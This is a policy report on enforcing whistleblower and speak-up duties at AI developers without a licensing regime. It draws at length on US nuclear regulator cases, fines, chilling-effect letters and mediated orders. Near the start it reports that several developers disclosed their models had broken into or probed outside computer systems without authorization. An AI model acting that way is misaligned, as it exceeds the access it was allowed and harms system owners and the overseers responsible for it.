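# Enforcing Speak-Up Requirements on AI Developers Without a Licensing Regime

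## What is a speak-up requirement, and why is there no AI license to attach it to?

A speak-up requirement is a duty on an employer to let workers raise safety concerns, to address them, and not to punish the people who raise them. Such duties matter most in industries where a hidden fault can harm outsiders, since employees are usually the first to notice it. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and other civilian uses of nuclear material, enforces this duty in the American nuclear industry.

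Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have a comparable problem. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which several developers disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside computer systems without authorization. According to a New York Times report that month, some OpenAI staff had told executives that the company was not monitoring its model tests closely enough, but the executives brushed this aside to avoid delaying releases. If that report is right, the employees' warnings had little effect.

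The NRC, which can revoke a company's license to operate, has worked on this kind of failure since at least 1993. No frontier developer holds such a federal license, so the practical question is how much of the NRC's work other authorities could do without one.

### Three different demands on an employer

The narrowest requirement a law can impose is that employers not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalize a worker for raising a concern. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) defines the key terms. "Protected activity" covers telling the employer or the NRC about a possible violation, refusing to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out the illegality, asking the NRC to act against the employer, and testifying before Congress or in an official proceeding. An "adverse action" is a change for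 the worse in a worker's pay, terms, conditions or privileges. It is retaliation only if the employer took it at least partly because of the protected activity, so a manager can still discipline someone who has raised a concern if the concern played no part in the decision.

This test depends on the rest of nuclear law, because the protected reports relate to requirements under the Atomic Energy Act and the Energy Reorganization Act. Nuclear operators must meet a great many such requirements, far more than the law places on AI developers. The same ban on retaliation, applied to AI without changes, might therefore not protect an engineer who raised a concern about something dangerous but legal.

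A law can also require companies to have somewhere to take a concern, someone competent to investigate it, and a process that ends in an answer. An outsider can check much of this without waiting for a complaint by asking how many concerns came in, how long they stayed open, and what the company did about them.

The broadest demand is for a workplace where people are willing to use the channels. It requires a result, and there may be no single act that breaches it. The evidence, such as surveys, interviews or a sudden drop in reports from one department, is also less conclusive.

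A hypothetical case shows why willingness to speak up needs separate attention. A test engineer at an AI company finds that a safety evaluation used an older version of the model than the one about to ship, and she reports it to the internal hotline. The hotline staff have the test rerun within a week and tell her that the new version passed. A month later she leaves for a job she had applied for before she found the problem. Her colleagues know about the report, but nobody has told them about the rerun or the job offer. They see only that she complained and then left, so the next one to notice a shortcut says nothing.

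Nobody punished the engineer, so a court would find no retaliation. The reporting channel also worked, yet the company still lost a warning it needed. This reluctance to raise concerns is known as a chilling effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) attributes it to what fellow workers perceive, and therefore suggests that management address them directly. When colleagues know that someone who faced an adverse action had raised concerns, management may do well to tell them, within the limits of privacy, that it has reviewed the matter, why the action was not retaliation, and that it still wants to hear their concerns.

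### What the NRC expects

The term "safety-conscious work environment" comes from the 1996 policy statement. The NRC defined it as a workplace where employees "feel free to raise concerns" with their managers or the agency without fear of punishment. It also expected concerns to be reviewed promptly, prioritized by their possible safety significance, and resolved with timely feedback to employees. The ban on retaliation has a separate and firmer basis in NRC regulations.

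Questions about how well the NRC protected people who came forward led it to set up a review team in 1993, and the team recommended the policy statement the following January. When the NRC published a draft in 1995, some commenters argued that it was unnecessary because the agency could get the environment it wanted by using its existing civil and criminal sanctions against those who discriminate. The example of the test engineer suggests that sanctions are not enough, because they apply to managers who retaliate, and no manager retaliated against her.

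Other objections had more effect. Commenters complained that the draft was too prescriptive about programs for handling employee concerns, and that its expectations about contractors amounted to new requirements adopted without the proper procedure. The NRC kept contractors and subcontractors within the policy and continued to hold licensees responsible for them. But it made clear that companies could decide whether they needed extra channels for raising concerns, such as an open-door policy, an ombudsman, a route through the quality assurance group or a dedicated employee concerns program. The NRC also dropped a passage about employees' duty to inform their employer, after commenters warned that it could discourage people from coming to the regulator. It still expects workers normally to tell their employer before they tell the NRC, or at the same time.

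In 2005 the NRC issued further guidance on good practice but did not make a rule. It wrote that it expects all licensees and contractors to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, "although not required by regulation". The guidance called for no action or written reply, and the NRC told its inspectors not to use it as a new standard. The year before, the agency had rejected a petition for a rule on training managers in the subject. It said it left companies discretion because a practice suited to a large plant may make no sense for an employer with a handful of staff. The guidance nonetheless records continuing weaknesses at every type of facility the NRC regulates.

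The expectation has since become part of a wider one about safety culture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web page *Safety Conscious Work Environment* describes an environment for raising concerns as one trait of a positive safety culture, under a further policy statement from 2011. By November 2025 the page also carried a banner about rescinding or revising guidance under two executive orders on diversity programs and gender, although the speak-up policy is about neither subject.

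The best-known American model of a speak-up workplace rests on an expectation that companies may, on paper, decline to meet. Companies take it seriously, perhaps partly because the agency that states the expectation also decides whether they can keep operating.

### What a license is

In law, a license is permission to do something that would otherwise be forbidden. Nobody may run a power reactor in the United States without one. The applicant has to satisfy the regulator before starting, so the regulator can ask questions while the answers can still affect what happens. A license also comes with conditions, and breaking one is a violation even if nobody is harmed. The holder has to admit inspectors and show them records. The regulator can also suspend or revoke the license, and that threat backs every milder measure, including the fines the NRC can impose for retaliation.

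A business without a license, by contrast, may do whatever the law does not prohibit. An authority has to find out about a breach, gather evidence and prove the case, usually after the event.

Waiting for complaints works well enough for many kinds of wrongdoing, but it is a poor fit for silence at work, because people who are afraid to complain rarely do. An authority that relies on complaints will tend to hear least from the workplaces with the worst problem. Inspection is valuable here because it lets the regulator examine a workplace without waiting for a complaint.

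### AI development without federal permission

No federal statute requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases an AI model in the United States, but the position has become less clear in practice. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, under which the government reviews frontier models before release. Senator Mark Warner's office, in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), called the framework voluntary but criticized the administration's oversight as unpredictable. In July, as the government neared a final version, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed as an open question whether the framework was truly voluntary. By October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a "de facto" licensing system, and the administration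 had still not published its text.

Even if Conner's description is right, the framework is a weak basis for a speak-up requirement. Workers cannot rely on a condition they cannot read. The public argument over the framework has also been about the national security risk of particular models, which has little to do with how a company treats its staff.

Attempts to put binding oversight into law stalled in September 2026. Early that month, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two senators meanwhile tried unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects.

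Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, went first on September 16 with his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required a "kill switch" in advanced models and made developers responsible for using it. According to the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first and that such an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. Paul offered a bipartisan study committee instead, but Kennedy refused, saying another study would mean more delay.

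On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also pushed a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require safety testing before new models are released (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Warner's office said that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The wider negotiations had stalled too. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. That same day, six companies signed a White House accord on model safety. Its pledges remain voluntary, although the signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

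Either proposal could still return by the ordinary route, since an objection to unanimous consent doesn't defeat a bill. But their central provisions concerned switches and tests. A House draft from June dealt more directly with speaking up. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a section that would stop frontier developers from retaliating against whistleblowers. The draft would also create federal licenses for the outside organizations that verify developers' work, but the developers themselves would still not need a license.

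The newest proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two House proposals, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only MONITOR would create a full licensing regime, requiring approval before each advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the administration already does. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the draft that senators were discussing in September, none of the three would displace stronger state laws.

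A MONITOR-style license would still differ from a nuclear operating license, because it would attach to the release of a model. A nuclear license covers years of continuous activity, which gives the regulator an ongoing reason to care about the workplace. The SAFE AI Act may be more interesting in this respect, although it has no license in the full sense. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external use, so an employee with a concern would have a public official on site.

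None of this is law, and it may not be for some time. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an appetite for heavy regulation in the Congress that takes office in January 2027, but points out that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three bills with support from both parties, has a single Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it on the first day of the new session, they would begin in the summer of 2028.

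Until then, enforcing a speak-up requirement on an AI developer means using powers that exist for other reasons or that stop short of a license. State attorneys general can act under state law, above all California's SB 53 of 2025, which includes protections for whistleblowers at leading AI labs, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. The European Union has its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose models. Government buyers can write terms into contracts, employees can complain to the US Labor Department, and regulators or courts can sometimes hold a company to its own promises. Each has to be judged on the same five tasks: setting a duty, detecting trouble, sanctioning a breach, ordering changes in the workplace, and checking that the changes last.

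## How does the US nuclear regulator punish retaliation?

The NRC bans retaliation at reactors under 10 CFR 50.7, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule, *Employee protection* (2011), applies to companies that hold or have applied for an NRC license, and to their contractors and subcontractors. Retaliation, which the rule calls discrimination, has to relate to a worker's "compensation, terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". The meaning of those words later decided the most serious retaliation case the NRC had brought in years.

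Matching rules cover other nuclear businesses. *Employee protection*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), contains the version for companies that handle nuclear fuel material. The rules protect workers even if their report never leads to a formal proceeding, and they also protect people who help someone else make a report. They do not protect a worker who deliberately causes a violation without direction from the employer.

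The rule also requires employers to post a notice to employees where they will see it on the way to or from work. Employers may not put anything in an employment agreement, or in the settlement of a complaint, that discourages a worker from taking concerns to the NRC. For breaches of these duties, as for retaliation, the NRC can fine the company, refuse it a license, or suspend or revoke the license it has.

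### From an allegation to a hearing

A worker who suspects retaliation can complain to the NRC, the Labor Department or both. At the NRC, the Office of Investigations gathers the evidence. The Office of Enforcement then leads every discrimination case, under the NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024), although regional offices start most other enforcement actions. If the conduct may be criminal, the NRC refers it to the Justice Department and normally delays its own action until prosecutors decide what to do.

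When the evidence suggests a violation, the NRC writes to the company and offers it a predecisional enforcement conference or mediation. At the conference, the company answers the allegation and describes what it has corrected. Conferences about retaliation are private, but the worker can attend and make a statement. Mediation can end in a binding order instead of a fine, as it did for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, in 2017, according to *NRC Issues TVA Confirmatory Order*.

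If the agency still finds a violation after the conference, it issues a notice of violation, often with a proposed fine. The eCFR's *Civil penalties* sets out the procedure for fines. The notice must state the dates, the facts, the provision at issue and the amount. The company can pay or send a written answer, normally within 20 days. A senior NRC official then drops the fine, reduces it or imposes it by order, and the company has another 20 days to request a hearing. If the company neither pays nor wins, the NRC can ask the Attorney General to collect the money in court.

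An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of administrative judges inside the NRC, hears the challenge, and the commissioners who head the agency can review its decision. The NRC staff must show that retaliation was more likely than not at least part of the reason for the employer's action. The employer can still win by proving, to the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

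### How the NRC sets a fine

The NRC grades violations from Severity Level IV, the least serious it normally grades, up to Severity Level I. In retaliation cases, the grade depends largely on the seniority of the managers involved. *TVA* (Wilson, 2021), a letter from the NRC's enforcement director, quotes the agency's examples. If a plant manager or a corporate line manager plays a significant role in a relatively mild action, such as verbal counseling, the violation is Level III. If an executive plays that role, the violation is Level II, however mild the action. An aggravating factor such as deliberate misconduct can raise the level.

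This scale makes sense if the aim is to prevent a chilling effect. A reprimand from a vice president may harm the recipient less than a dismissal by a shift supervisor, but more of the workforce is likely to hear about it and take it as company policy.

Each level has a base penalty, which is higher for operations that hold more nuclear material and could do more harm. The NRC then asks whether the company deserves credit for identifying the violation and whether it corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly. The Enforcement Manual combines the answers as follows.

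| | Prompt and thorough correction | Slow or incomplete correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit for identifying the violation** | No fine | Base penalty |
| **No credit for identifying it** | Base penalty | Twice the base penalty |

Officials can depart from the table, and they normally expect a Level I or II violation to result in a fine. If a Level III violation was not willful and the site has had no recent serious enforcement action, they usually do not consider who identified the violation. NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists a July clarification of when the agency considers a fine for discrimination.

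The credit for identification makes more sense for a leaking valve than for retaliation. To earn it, a company has to recognize a problem that needs correcting, and a company that denies retaliating can hardly claim that it identified the retaliation. If it contests the case and loses, the base penalty is usually the lowest it can get.

Finally, the NRC checks the result against the legal maximum. The Atomic Energy Act set this at $100,000 per violation per day (NRC, 2018), and the agency adjusts it for inflation. The maximum is now $372,240. The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) left it unchanged because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the price data for October 2025. Because the limit applies to each day separately, the total maximum for a long violation could be much higher.

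### Wolf Creek

The Wolf Creek case in Kansas is a simple example of the calculation. On October 31, 2016, during a refueling outage, a contractor's site superintendent filed a report alleging that a crane had touched equipment inside the reactor's containment building. Two days later, the superintendent spoke directly to Wolf Creek's management, alleging retaliation, a chilled work environment and an attempted cover-up by an employee.

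The next day Wolf Creek opened an investigation, supposedly into these concerns. During the investigation, the company blocked the superintendent's badge and told the contractor to put the superintendent on paid leave. The NRC found in its notice of violation, *Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation* (2018), that the company had mainly investigated the superintendent's behavior and had not reviewed the retaliation claim. The agency also found that the company had been intent on keeping the superintendent away for the rest of the outage.

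Wolf Creek denied the violation, arguing mainly that paid leave is not an adverse action. The NRC replied that it was an adverse action in this case, because the company had removed the superintendent from the site before anyone had properly addressed the concerns. The NRC chose Severity Level II because of the seniority of the managers involved. The base penalty at that level was $232,000.

The company got no credit for identifying the violation, because the NRC had done that. Whether it deserved credit for correcting the violation was less clear, because it had promptly started two inquiries but neither dealt with the retaliation claim. A week after the conference, it sent the NRC a list of further measures, including training for executives on the work environment and changes to the panel that reviews personnel decisions. The NRC found this sufficient for the credit and kept the proposed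 fine at $232,000. Without the credit, the formula would have doubled the fine, subject to the legal maximum.

The formula therefore gave Wolf Creek a financial reason to improve its workplace, but the company chose the improvements itself, and the notice did not order it to carry them out. The process was also slow. Colleagues could see within days that the superintendent had been removed from the site, but the NRC did not propose the fine until December 2018, more than two years later.

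### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The TVA case began with employees accusing each other. Michael McBrearty, who worked in licensing at TVA's Sequoyah plant, had raised concerns about the handling of two technical violations and about a possible chilling effect in the corporate licensing department, according to *NRC Cites TVA, Two Senior Leaders for Discrimination Violations* in Nuclear Employer Alert, a newsletter for nuclear employers. In March 2018 Erin Henderson, who ran that department, filed an internal complaint alleging that several people, including McBrearty and a subordinate named Beth Wetzel, were trying to intimidate and undermine her.

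TVA's lawyers investigated and in May upheld the complaint against McBrearty. TVA put him on leave with full pay and benefits, and he resigned 83 days later to take another job. Wetzel had meanwhile written to Joseph Shea, the vice president who supervised Henderson, accusing Henderson of using company procedures to punish people. TVA's lawyers judged these messages to be part of a pattern of harassment and recommended dismissal. Shea agreed, and an internal review board found no retaliation. Wetzel went on paid leave in October, signed a separation agreement in December but withdrew from it within a week, and lost her job in January 2019.

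The NRC staff saw the internal investigation and review as a cover for retaliation. In August 2020 they cited TVA for four violations. Two, one for each worker, were for Henderson's complaint and the investigation it set off. The other two were for McBrearty's paid leave and for Wetzel's leave and dismissal. The staff also banned Shea from NRC-licensed work for five years and sent Henderson a personal notice of violation for deliberate misconduct. TVA denied all four violations, but the NRC fined it $606,942 in October.

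The penalty totaled $606,942 because the NRC capped two larger amounts at the legal maximum. It had grouped the violations into two problems, one for each worker. The problem involving McBrearty was Level II, with a base penalty of $240,000, which doubled to $480,000 because TVA got no credit for identification or correction. The problem involving Wetzel was Level I because of Shea's rank and what the staff considered deliberate misconduct, and its penalty came to $600,000. The maximum for a single-day violation was then $303,471, so the NRC reduced both penalties to that amount.

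The cases against the two managers ended first. Shea challenged the decision to let his ban take effect before a hearing. A licensing board majority found that the staff had no evidence that TVA's lawyers and review board had provided cover for deliberate misconduct by Shea, and the commissioners unanimously agreed in January 2021. A week later the staff withdrew the ban on Shea and the notice to Henderson.

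In February, Wilson lowered the severity of three of the four violations because deliberate misconduct was no longer part of the case. The fine stayed the same because, although both problems were now Level II, twice the base penalty for that level was still far above the maximum. For a company that earns no credit, differences in severity at the top of the scale no longer affected the fine.

The case against the company lasted until November, when another Atomic Safety and Licensing Board threw out three violations and part of the fourth without a full hearing (*Memorandum and Order*, 2021). The staff had argued that an action counts as retaliation if it would deter a reasonable worker from raising concerns. The board held that the nuclear statute covers only actions that change someone's pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment. It found that neither a colleague's complaint nor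 an investigation does that, and that paid leave alone doesn't either.

The board relied on a comparison with the Civil Rights Act of 1964. That law's ban on discrimination in employment is narrower than its ban on retaliation, and the Supreme Court has held that their different wording matters. The nuclear statute uses almost the same words as the narrower ban. The board noted that other laws go further. The False Claims Act, for example, expressly protects workers from suspension, threats and harassment.

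Only Wetzel's dismissal remained. The board called the evidence of retaliation "scant" but thought the dispute needed a hearing. Before one was held, the NRC staff withdrew all four violations and the fine on November 8, 2021, and the board closed the case two days later, according to Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021). Pillsbury, the law firm that represented TVA, says the outcome confirmed the board's ruling as a precedent. But the staff did not appeal, so the commissioners never decided whether the board had read the law correctly.

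Employers had a reasonable complaint about the staff's theory. The Nuclear Employer Alert pointed out that TVA could hardly ignore Henderson's allegations and could not know which side was right before it investigated. If the investigation itself counts as retaliation, a company in that position may break the law just by trying to find out what happened.

Under the board's ruling, an employer can remove someone from the workplace for 83 days on full pay without committing an adverse action, as long as the leave is reasonable. The person's colleagues may still conclude that raising concerns is dangerous. The ruling seems to weaken the NRC's argument in the Wolf Creek case, although the blocked badge and the neglected concerns might set that case apart. Legislators writing a similar rule for AI companies would need broader wording to cover this kind of treatment.

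### Action against individual managers

A five-year ban from an industry is much more serious for a manager than a fine paid by the employer. It also needs strong evidence, as a case from the St. Lucie plant in Florida illustrates. Meindertsma's *St. Lucie Retaliation Violation* describes how a contractor's supervisor filed a report in March 2017 about a requirement for workers to wear several radiation monitors. The next day, a vice president of Florida Power & Light, the plant's owner, contacted the contractor about the report. The contractor then canceled the supervisor's next assignment, at another Florida Power & Light plant.

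The NRC found retaliation even though the companies argued that the supervisor had lost no working time. It proposed fining the utility $232,000. It cited the contractor but did not fine it, partly because the utility had started the affair.

The evidence against the vice president included suspicious timing and a work journal that appeared to be backdated. The vice president produced the journal, which seemed to support an innocent explanation, after learning of the apparent violation. The utility doubted that it was authentic and commissioned forensic tests, which indicated that the entries were less than a year old, when they should have been about two years old. The NRC imposed a five-year ban for both the retaliation and the false information.

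In the TVA case, by contrast, Shea had followed legal advice and put the decision before a review board. That record supported Shea's claim to have acted properly. Such procedures can prevent retaliation if the reviewers are independent and have all the facts. They also make it harder to prove that an individual manager retaliated deliberately, even if the reviewers relied on what that manager told them.

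The ban depends on the licensing system. The NRC justifies it by saying that it no longer has reasonable assurance that licensed activities will comply with its rules if the person takes part in them. An authority that issues no licenses would need another legal basis for barring a manager from an industry.

### Why the worker's compensation comes from elsewhere

None of the money from these fines goes to the worker. According to the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*, the agency can only take enforcement action, while the Labor Department provides personal remedies. A worker who files a complaint with that department within 180 days can seek reinstatement, back pay and damages.

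The Labor Department can try to restore a dismissed worker's job and income, while the NRC is concerned with the chilling effect on the plant's other workers. A private settlement can compensate the dismissed worker without removing that chilling effect, so the NRC needs to be able to act even when the worker is satisfied. The drawback is that workers may have to pursue a separate case, with its own deadline, while the NRC investigates the same events.

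### What a fine costs compared with a shutdown

A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours on a full day. If its owner sells the power at $40 per megawatt-hour, each day offline costs $960,000 in lost sales. At that price, the Wolf Creek fine equals less than six hours of lost output, and the TVA fine would have equaled about fifteen hours had it survived. Today's maximum fine for a single-day violation equals a little over nine hours. The actual cost of an outage depends on power prices and on whether the owner has to buy replacement electricity, but the fines are small by comparison under any plausible assumption.

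The NRC proposed to charge each operating reactor an annual fee of $5,553,000 for fiscal 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Nuke Fees for 2026* (2026). This routine fee is about fifteen times the maximum fine for a single day.

The NRC could fine companies far more by counting each day of a violation separately. If it had treated McBrearty's leave as a continuing violation, the maximum fine for 83 days would have been about $25 million. Instead it used the single-day figure, and its fines are generally modest. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 serious enforcement actions of all kinds in 2025. Only 12 came with a proposed fine, none against a reactor licensee. The fines totaled $203,400, less than the amount proposed for Wolf Creek alone.

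The NRC regards the large share of notices without fines as a good sign, because it suggests that most companies find and correct their own violations. This interpretation is less convincing for retaliation, because there are also fewer cases when workers are too frightened to report it.

A one-day delay in restarting a plant can cost a utility more than the NRC would fine it for punishing the person whose concern caused the delay. A utility that considered only the fine might reasonably decide that silencing a critic during an outage was worth the risk. If the system deters retaliation, it must do so mostly through the threat to managers' careers, the publicity, and above all the company's continuing dependence on the NRC for permission to run the plant. The NRC is unlikely to revoke a license over a single dismissal. But a finding of retaliation gives it a reason to doubt what the company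 tells it about safety, and even a short delay while it checks could cost the company far more than the fine.

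## How does the nuclear regulator act before retaliation is proved?

Proving retaliation can take years, as it did at Wolf Creek, and the attempt can fail, as it did against TVA. Workers can stop raising concerns much sooner. The NRC can therefore also address the workplace as a whole without proving that a manager punished someone. It can send a public letter, negotiate a binding order, or impose an order and keep a plant shut until conditions improve.

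### When the NRC considers a workplace chilled

A chilling-effect letter is a public letter in which the NRC tells an employer that its workers may be afraid to speak and asks what the employer will do about it. Under the NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), a review board of agency staff considers whether to send one. The board needs to know how many workers are reluctant to speak, where they work, which channels they avoid, and what kinds of concern they keep to themselves. The NRC has historically thought that a group may need management's attention if at least 20% of its members give negative answers. It worries more when people avoid their supervisor or the corrective action program, a plant's ordinary system for reporting and fixing problems, than when they avoid a backup channel.

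The silence also has to involve nuclear, quality or radiological concerns. If workers are afraid to complain about sexual harassment but would still report a leak, the NRC cannot conclude that the workplace is chilled under its own definition. An authority that applied this test to AI companies would first have to decide which concerns count.

Some of the evidence comes from workers' complaints to the NRC. NRC staff look more closely at a site with one reactor, or with fewer than 800 people, when its complaints exceed 2.25 times the industry median. The multiple is 3 for two reactors and 4.5 for three, because larger workforces produce more complaints. The NRC never uses an annual median below three, so the threshold for a small site is at least 6.75 complaints.

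Palisades, a one-reactor plant in Michigan, passed that mark well before it received a chilling-effect letter in October 2026. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists one complaint from the site in each of 2022 and 2023, three in 2024, eight in 2025 and twelve in the first nine months of 2026. The NRC can make this comparison only because it receives complaints from the whole industry. No authority has a similar baseline for AI companies, and there may be too few frontier developers for a median to be useful.

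A high count can also mean that workers trust the regulator, so staff have to read it alongside other evidence. They look at the share of anonymous complaints, what inspectors have seen, whether employees have stopped using the company's own channels, and whether the company has been settling retaliation claims in a way that hides a wider problem. The manual gives the most weight to what the company is already doing about the problem. The NRC normally sends a letter only if it concludes that the workplace is chilled and that the company is not making enough progress. It has good reason for caution, since telling a healthy workforce that colleagues are afraid could make people nervous about speaking up.

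These criteria may change. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) noted in September that the NRC is revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under Executive Order 14300, along with its oversight of reactors.

### What a chilling-effect letter can compel

The company normally has 30 days to reply. The NRC asks it to assess whether employees are willing to raise concerns, describe what it will correct, and explain how it will measure the results. People from outside the affected group should carry out the assessment. The NRC also wants the company to justify its choice of people to interview or survey, because a survey that left out contractors, for example, could miss the problem.

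The NRC publishes both the letter and the reply, and asks the company to tell the affected workers about the letter. Much of the letter's value comes from workers learning that the regulator knows about the problem and will watch what management does, which may make some of them more willing to speak. At a power reactor, the company's reply also affects the NRC's regular assessment of the plant.

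If the company's reply is weak, NRC staff first ask for more information, inspect the site, or do both. They can also interview workers to check the company's survey. They close the matter only when they decide the company has made reasonable progress, and they may keep monitoring it through routine inspections afterward. If the problems at the workplace are severe, the NRC can order an independent evaluation or continuing oversight by an outside organization.

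The standard letter therefore cannot make a company change anything, and refusing its requests would not in itself break an NRC rule. But a company that refused could expect more inspectors and perhaps an order, and it would still need the NRC's goodwill for everything else it wanted to do at the plant.

The NRC can require a reply, as it did with a research reactor at the University of Missouri. In May 2000 it began to investigate whether managers there had retaliated against a senior research scientist for raising safety concerns. The investigators could not substantiate the claim and identified no violation, but they did substantiate an anonymous allegation that reactor staff were reluctant to take safety concerns to management for fear of retaliation.

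The NRC (2001) then wrote to the university's chancellor. It had cited the reactor in 1994 for retaliating against two employees, and the university had responded with measures to reassure the staff. The agency now doubted that those measures had lasted. It required the university to reply in writing and under oath within 60 days, assessing whether employees felt free to report problems and whether the earlier measures still worked. If they did not, the university also had to explain how it planned to deal with the problem. The agency requested a public meeting to discuss the results but did not require one.

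The NRC relied on 10 CFR 2.204, its rule on demands for information, and said it would use the reply to decide what action to take, if any. The university was therefore legally bound to examine its workplace and give an honest account of it. The letter did not oblige the university to carry out the plans it described. Even so, the NRC achieved more than it could have with a fine, because there was no violation to punish.

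The NRC can also write to a company after someone else has proved retaliation. PSEG runs the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey, where Robert Scull, a security manager, believed he had too few assistants to keep the site secure. In June 2013 a federal jury found that his 2009 firing was retaliation for his plan to tell the NRC, and awarded him $400,000, according to the Star Tribune's *NRC warns NJ nuclear plant operator about firing of security chief*. The employer that lost the case was Wackenhut/G4S, a contractor, according to a letter from an NRC lawyer (Clark, 2013).

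PSEG was not a party to the lawsuit. But the Associated Press' *Feds Warn NJ Nuclear Plant Operator Over Firing* (2013) reported that the NRC holds plant operators responsible for their contractors. In July, the NRC wrote to PSEG about the chilling effect the firing might have. Utility Dive reported that the company had 30 days to explain how it would avoid that effect. PSEG told reporters that its employees do raise concerns and that it would "again reinforce" that it expects them to.

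The NRC could act on the jury's verdict without completing its own investigation, but by then Scull's colleagues had had four years to draw conclusions from his firing. In March 2014 the NRC stopped using the term "chilling-effect letter" for requests that follow a finding of discrimination. Those requests now have another name, and the NRC uses the term only for cases without such a finding.

The Palisades letter fits the current definition. Holtec, the plant's owner, is trying to make it the first American reactor to return to service after closing for decommissioning. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported that most staff felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns, but that employees in the supply chain and quality assurance departments were hesitant to use all the available channels. Quality assurance exists to find faults, so hesitancy there is particularly worrying. Inspectors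 also found that managers had opportunities to notice the problem and that their efforts to address it had not worked.

The inspectors found no violation, and the letter to Holtec contains only requests. The NRC asked Holtec to commission an independent evaluation and to send a plan for it within 30 days. It also wrote that it remained confident the problem would not adversely affect the restart, partly because other people check the two departments' work. Three days later, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (Combs, 2026) reported that the NRC would let Holtec retrieve a fuel assembly that had tipped during loading. By the end of November, the company had finished loading the fuel and reassembled the reactor head, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

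### How mediation turns promises into duties

Unlike a chilling-effect letter, a confirmatory order makes the company's promises legally binding. The company has to consent, and the NRC often obtains its consent through mediation between the company and the agency, which takes place after investigators have found evidence of a violation.

The NRC also offers the worker and employer mediation much earlier, as an alternative to an investigation. To qualify, the worker must describe a protected activity, an adverse action, a manager who knew about the activity, and some link between the activity and the action. Mediation can settle the worker's claim quickly, but the settlement may not help the rest of the workforce.

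A case from the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin shows how the later kind of mediation works. In March 2005 the NRC began investigating the treatment of a senior reactor operator. The investigators concluded that managers had retaliated against the operator, partly for raising safety concerns through the corrective action program. World Nuclear News' *Regulator confirms protection for employees* reports that the NRC found that raising the issue had affected the operator's evaluation. This penalty was small compared with dismissal, but it punished the operator for using the system that employees are supposed to use.

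In August 2006 the NRC notified Nuclear Management Company, which ran the plant, of an apparent violation of 10 CFR 50.7. The company could reply in writing, attend an enforcement conference or try mediation. It chose mediation and met the agency in Green Bay on October 31, with a professional mediator who had no power to decide the case. The two sides reached an agreement, and on December 20 the company consented to an order and gave up its right to a hearing.

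The NRC's *In the Matter of Nuclear Management Company* (2007) sets out the result. The company had to:

- revise its policy on writing corrective action reports within nine months, and train employees and managers in it;
- explain its safety culture policy to employees by June 30, 2007, and let them ask questions in a live forum;
- train supervisors and managers who had had no recent training in maintaining a safety-conscious work environment;
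- hold focus groups at Point Beach to find out why earlier surveys had produced poor results, and draw up plans to address the problems by March 30, 2007;
- survey Point Beach again by the end of 2008, and send the NRC an analysis and its planned corrections within three months of getting the results;
- keep a process for checking that disciplinary and other adverse actions comply with the rules on retaliation.

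These promises became binding on January 3, 2007, when the NRC issued the order with immediate effect. One part of the order lists what the company "agrees" to do. The next part modifies six reactor licenses and repeats the promises with the word "shall". Before the order was issued, the company had agreed to act and had consented to an order, but its licenses had not changed. Once the order took effect, missing a deadline would have been a violation in itself, whether or not anyone suffered retaliation.

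The order also covered employees at all four of the company's plants, including Palisades, rather than only the operator's own workplace. The commitments were meant to remain in force if any of the licenses were transferred to another company, such as through the sale of a plant.

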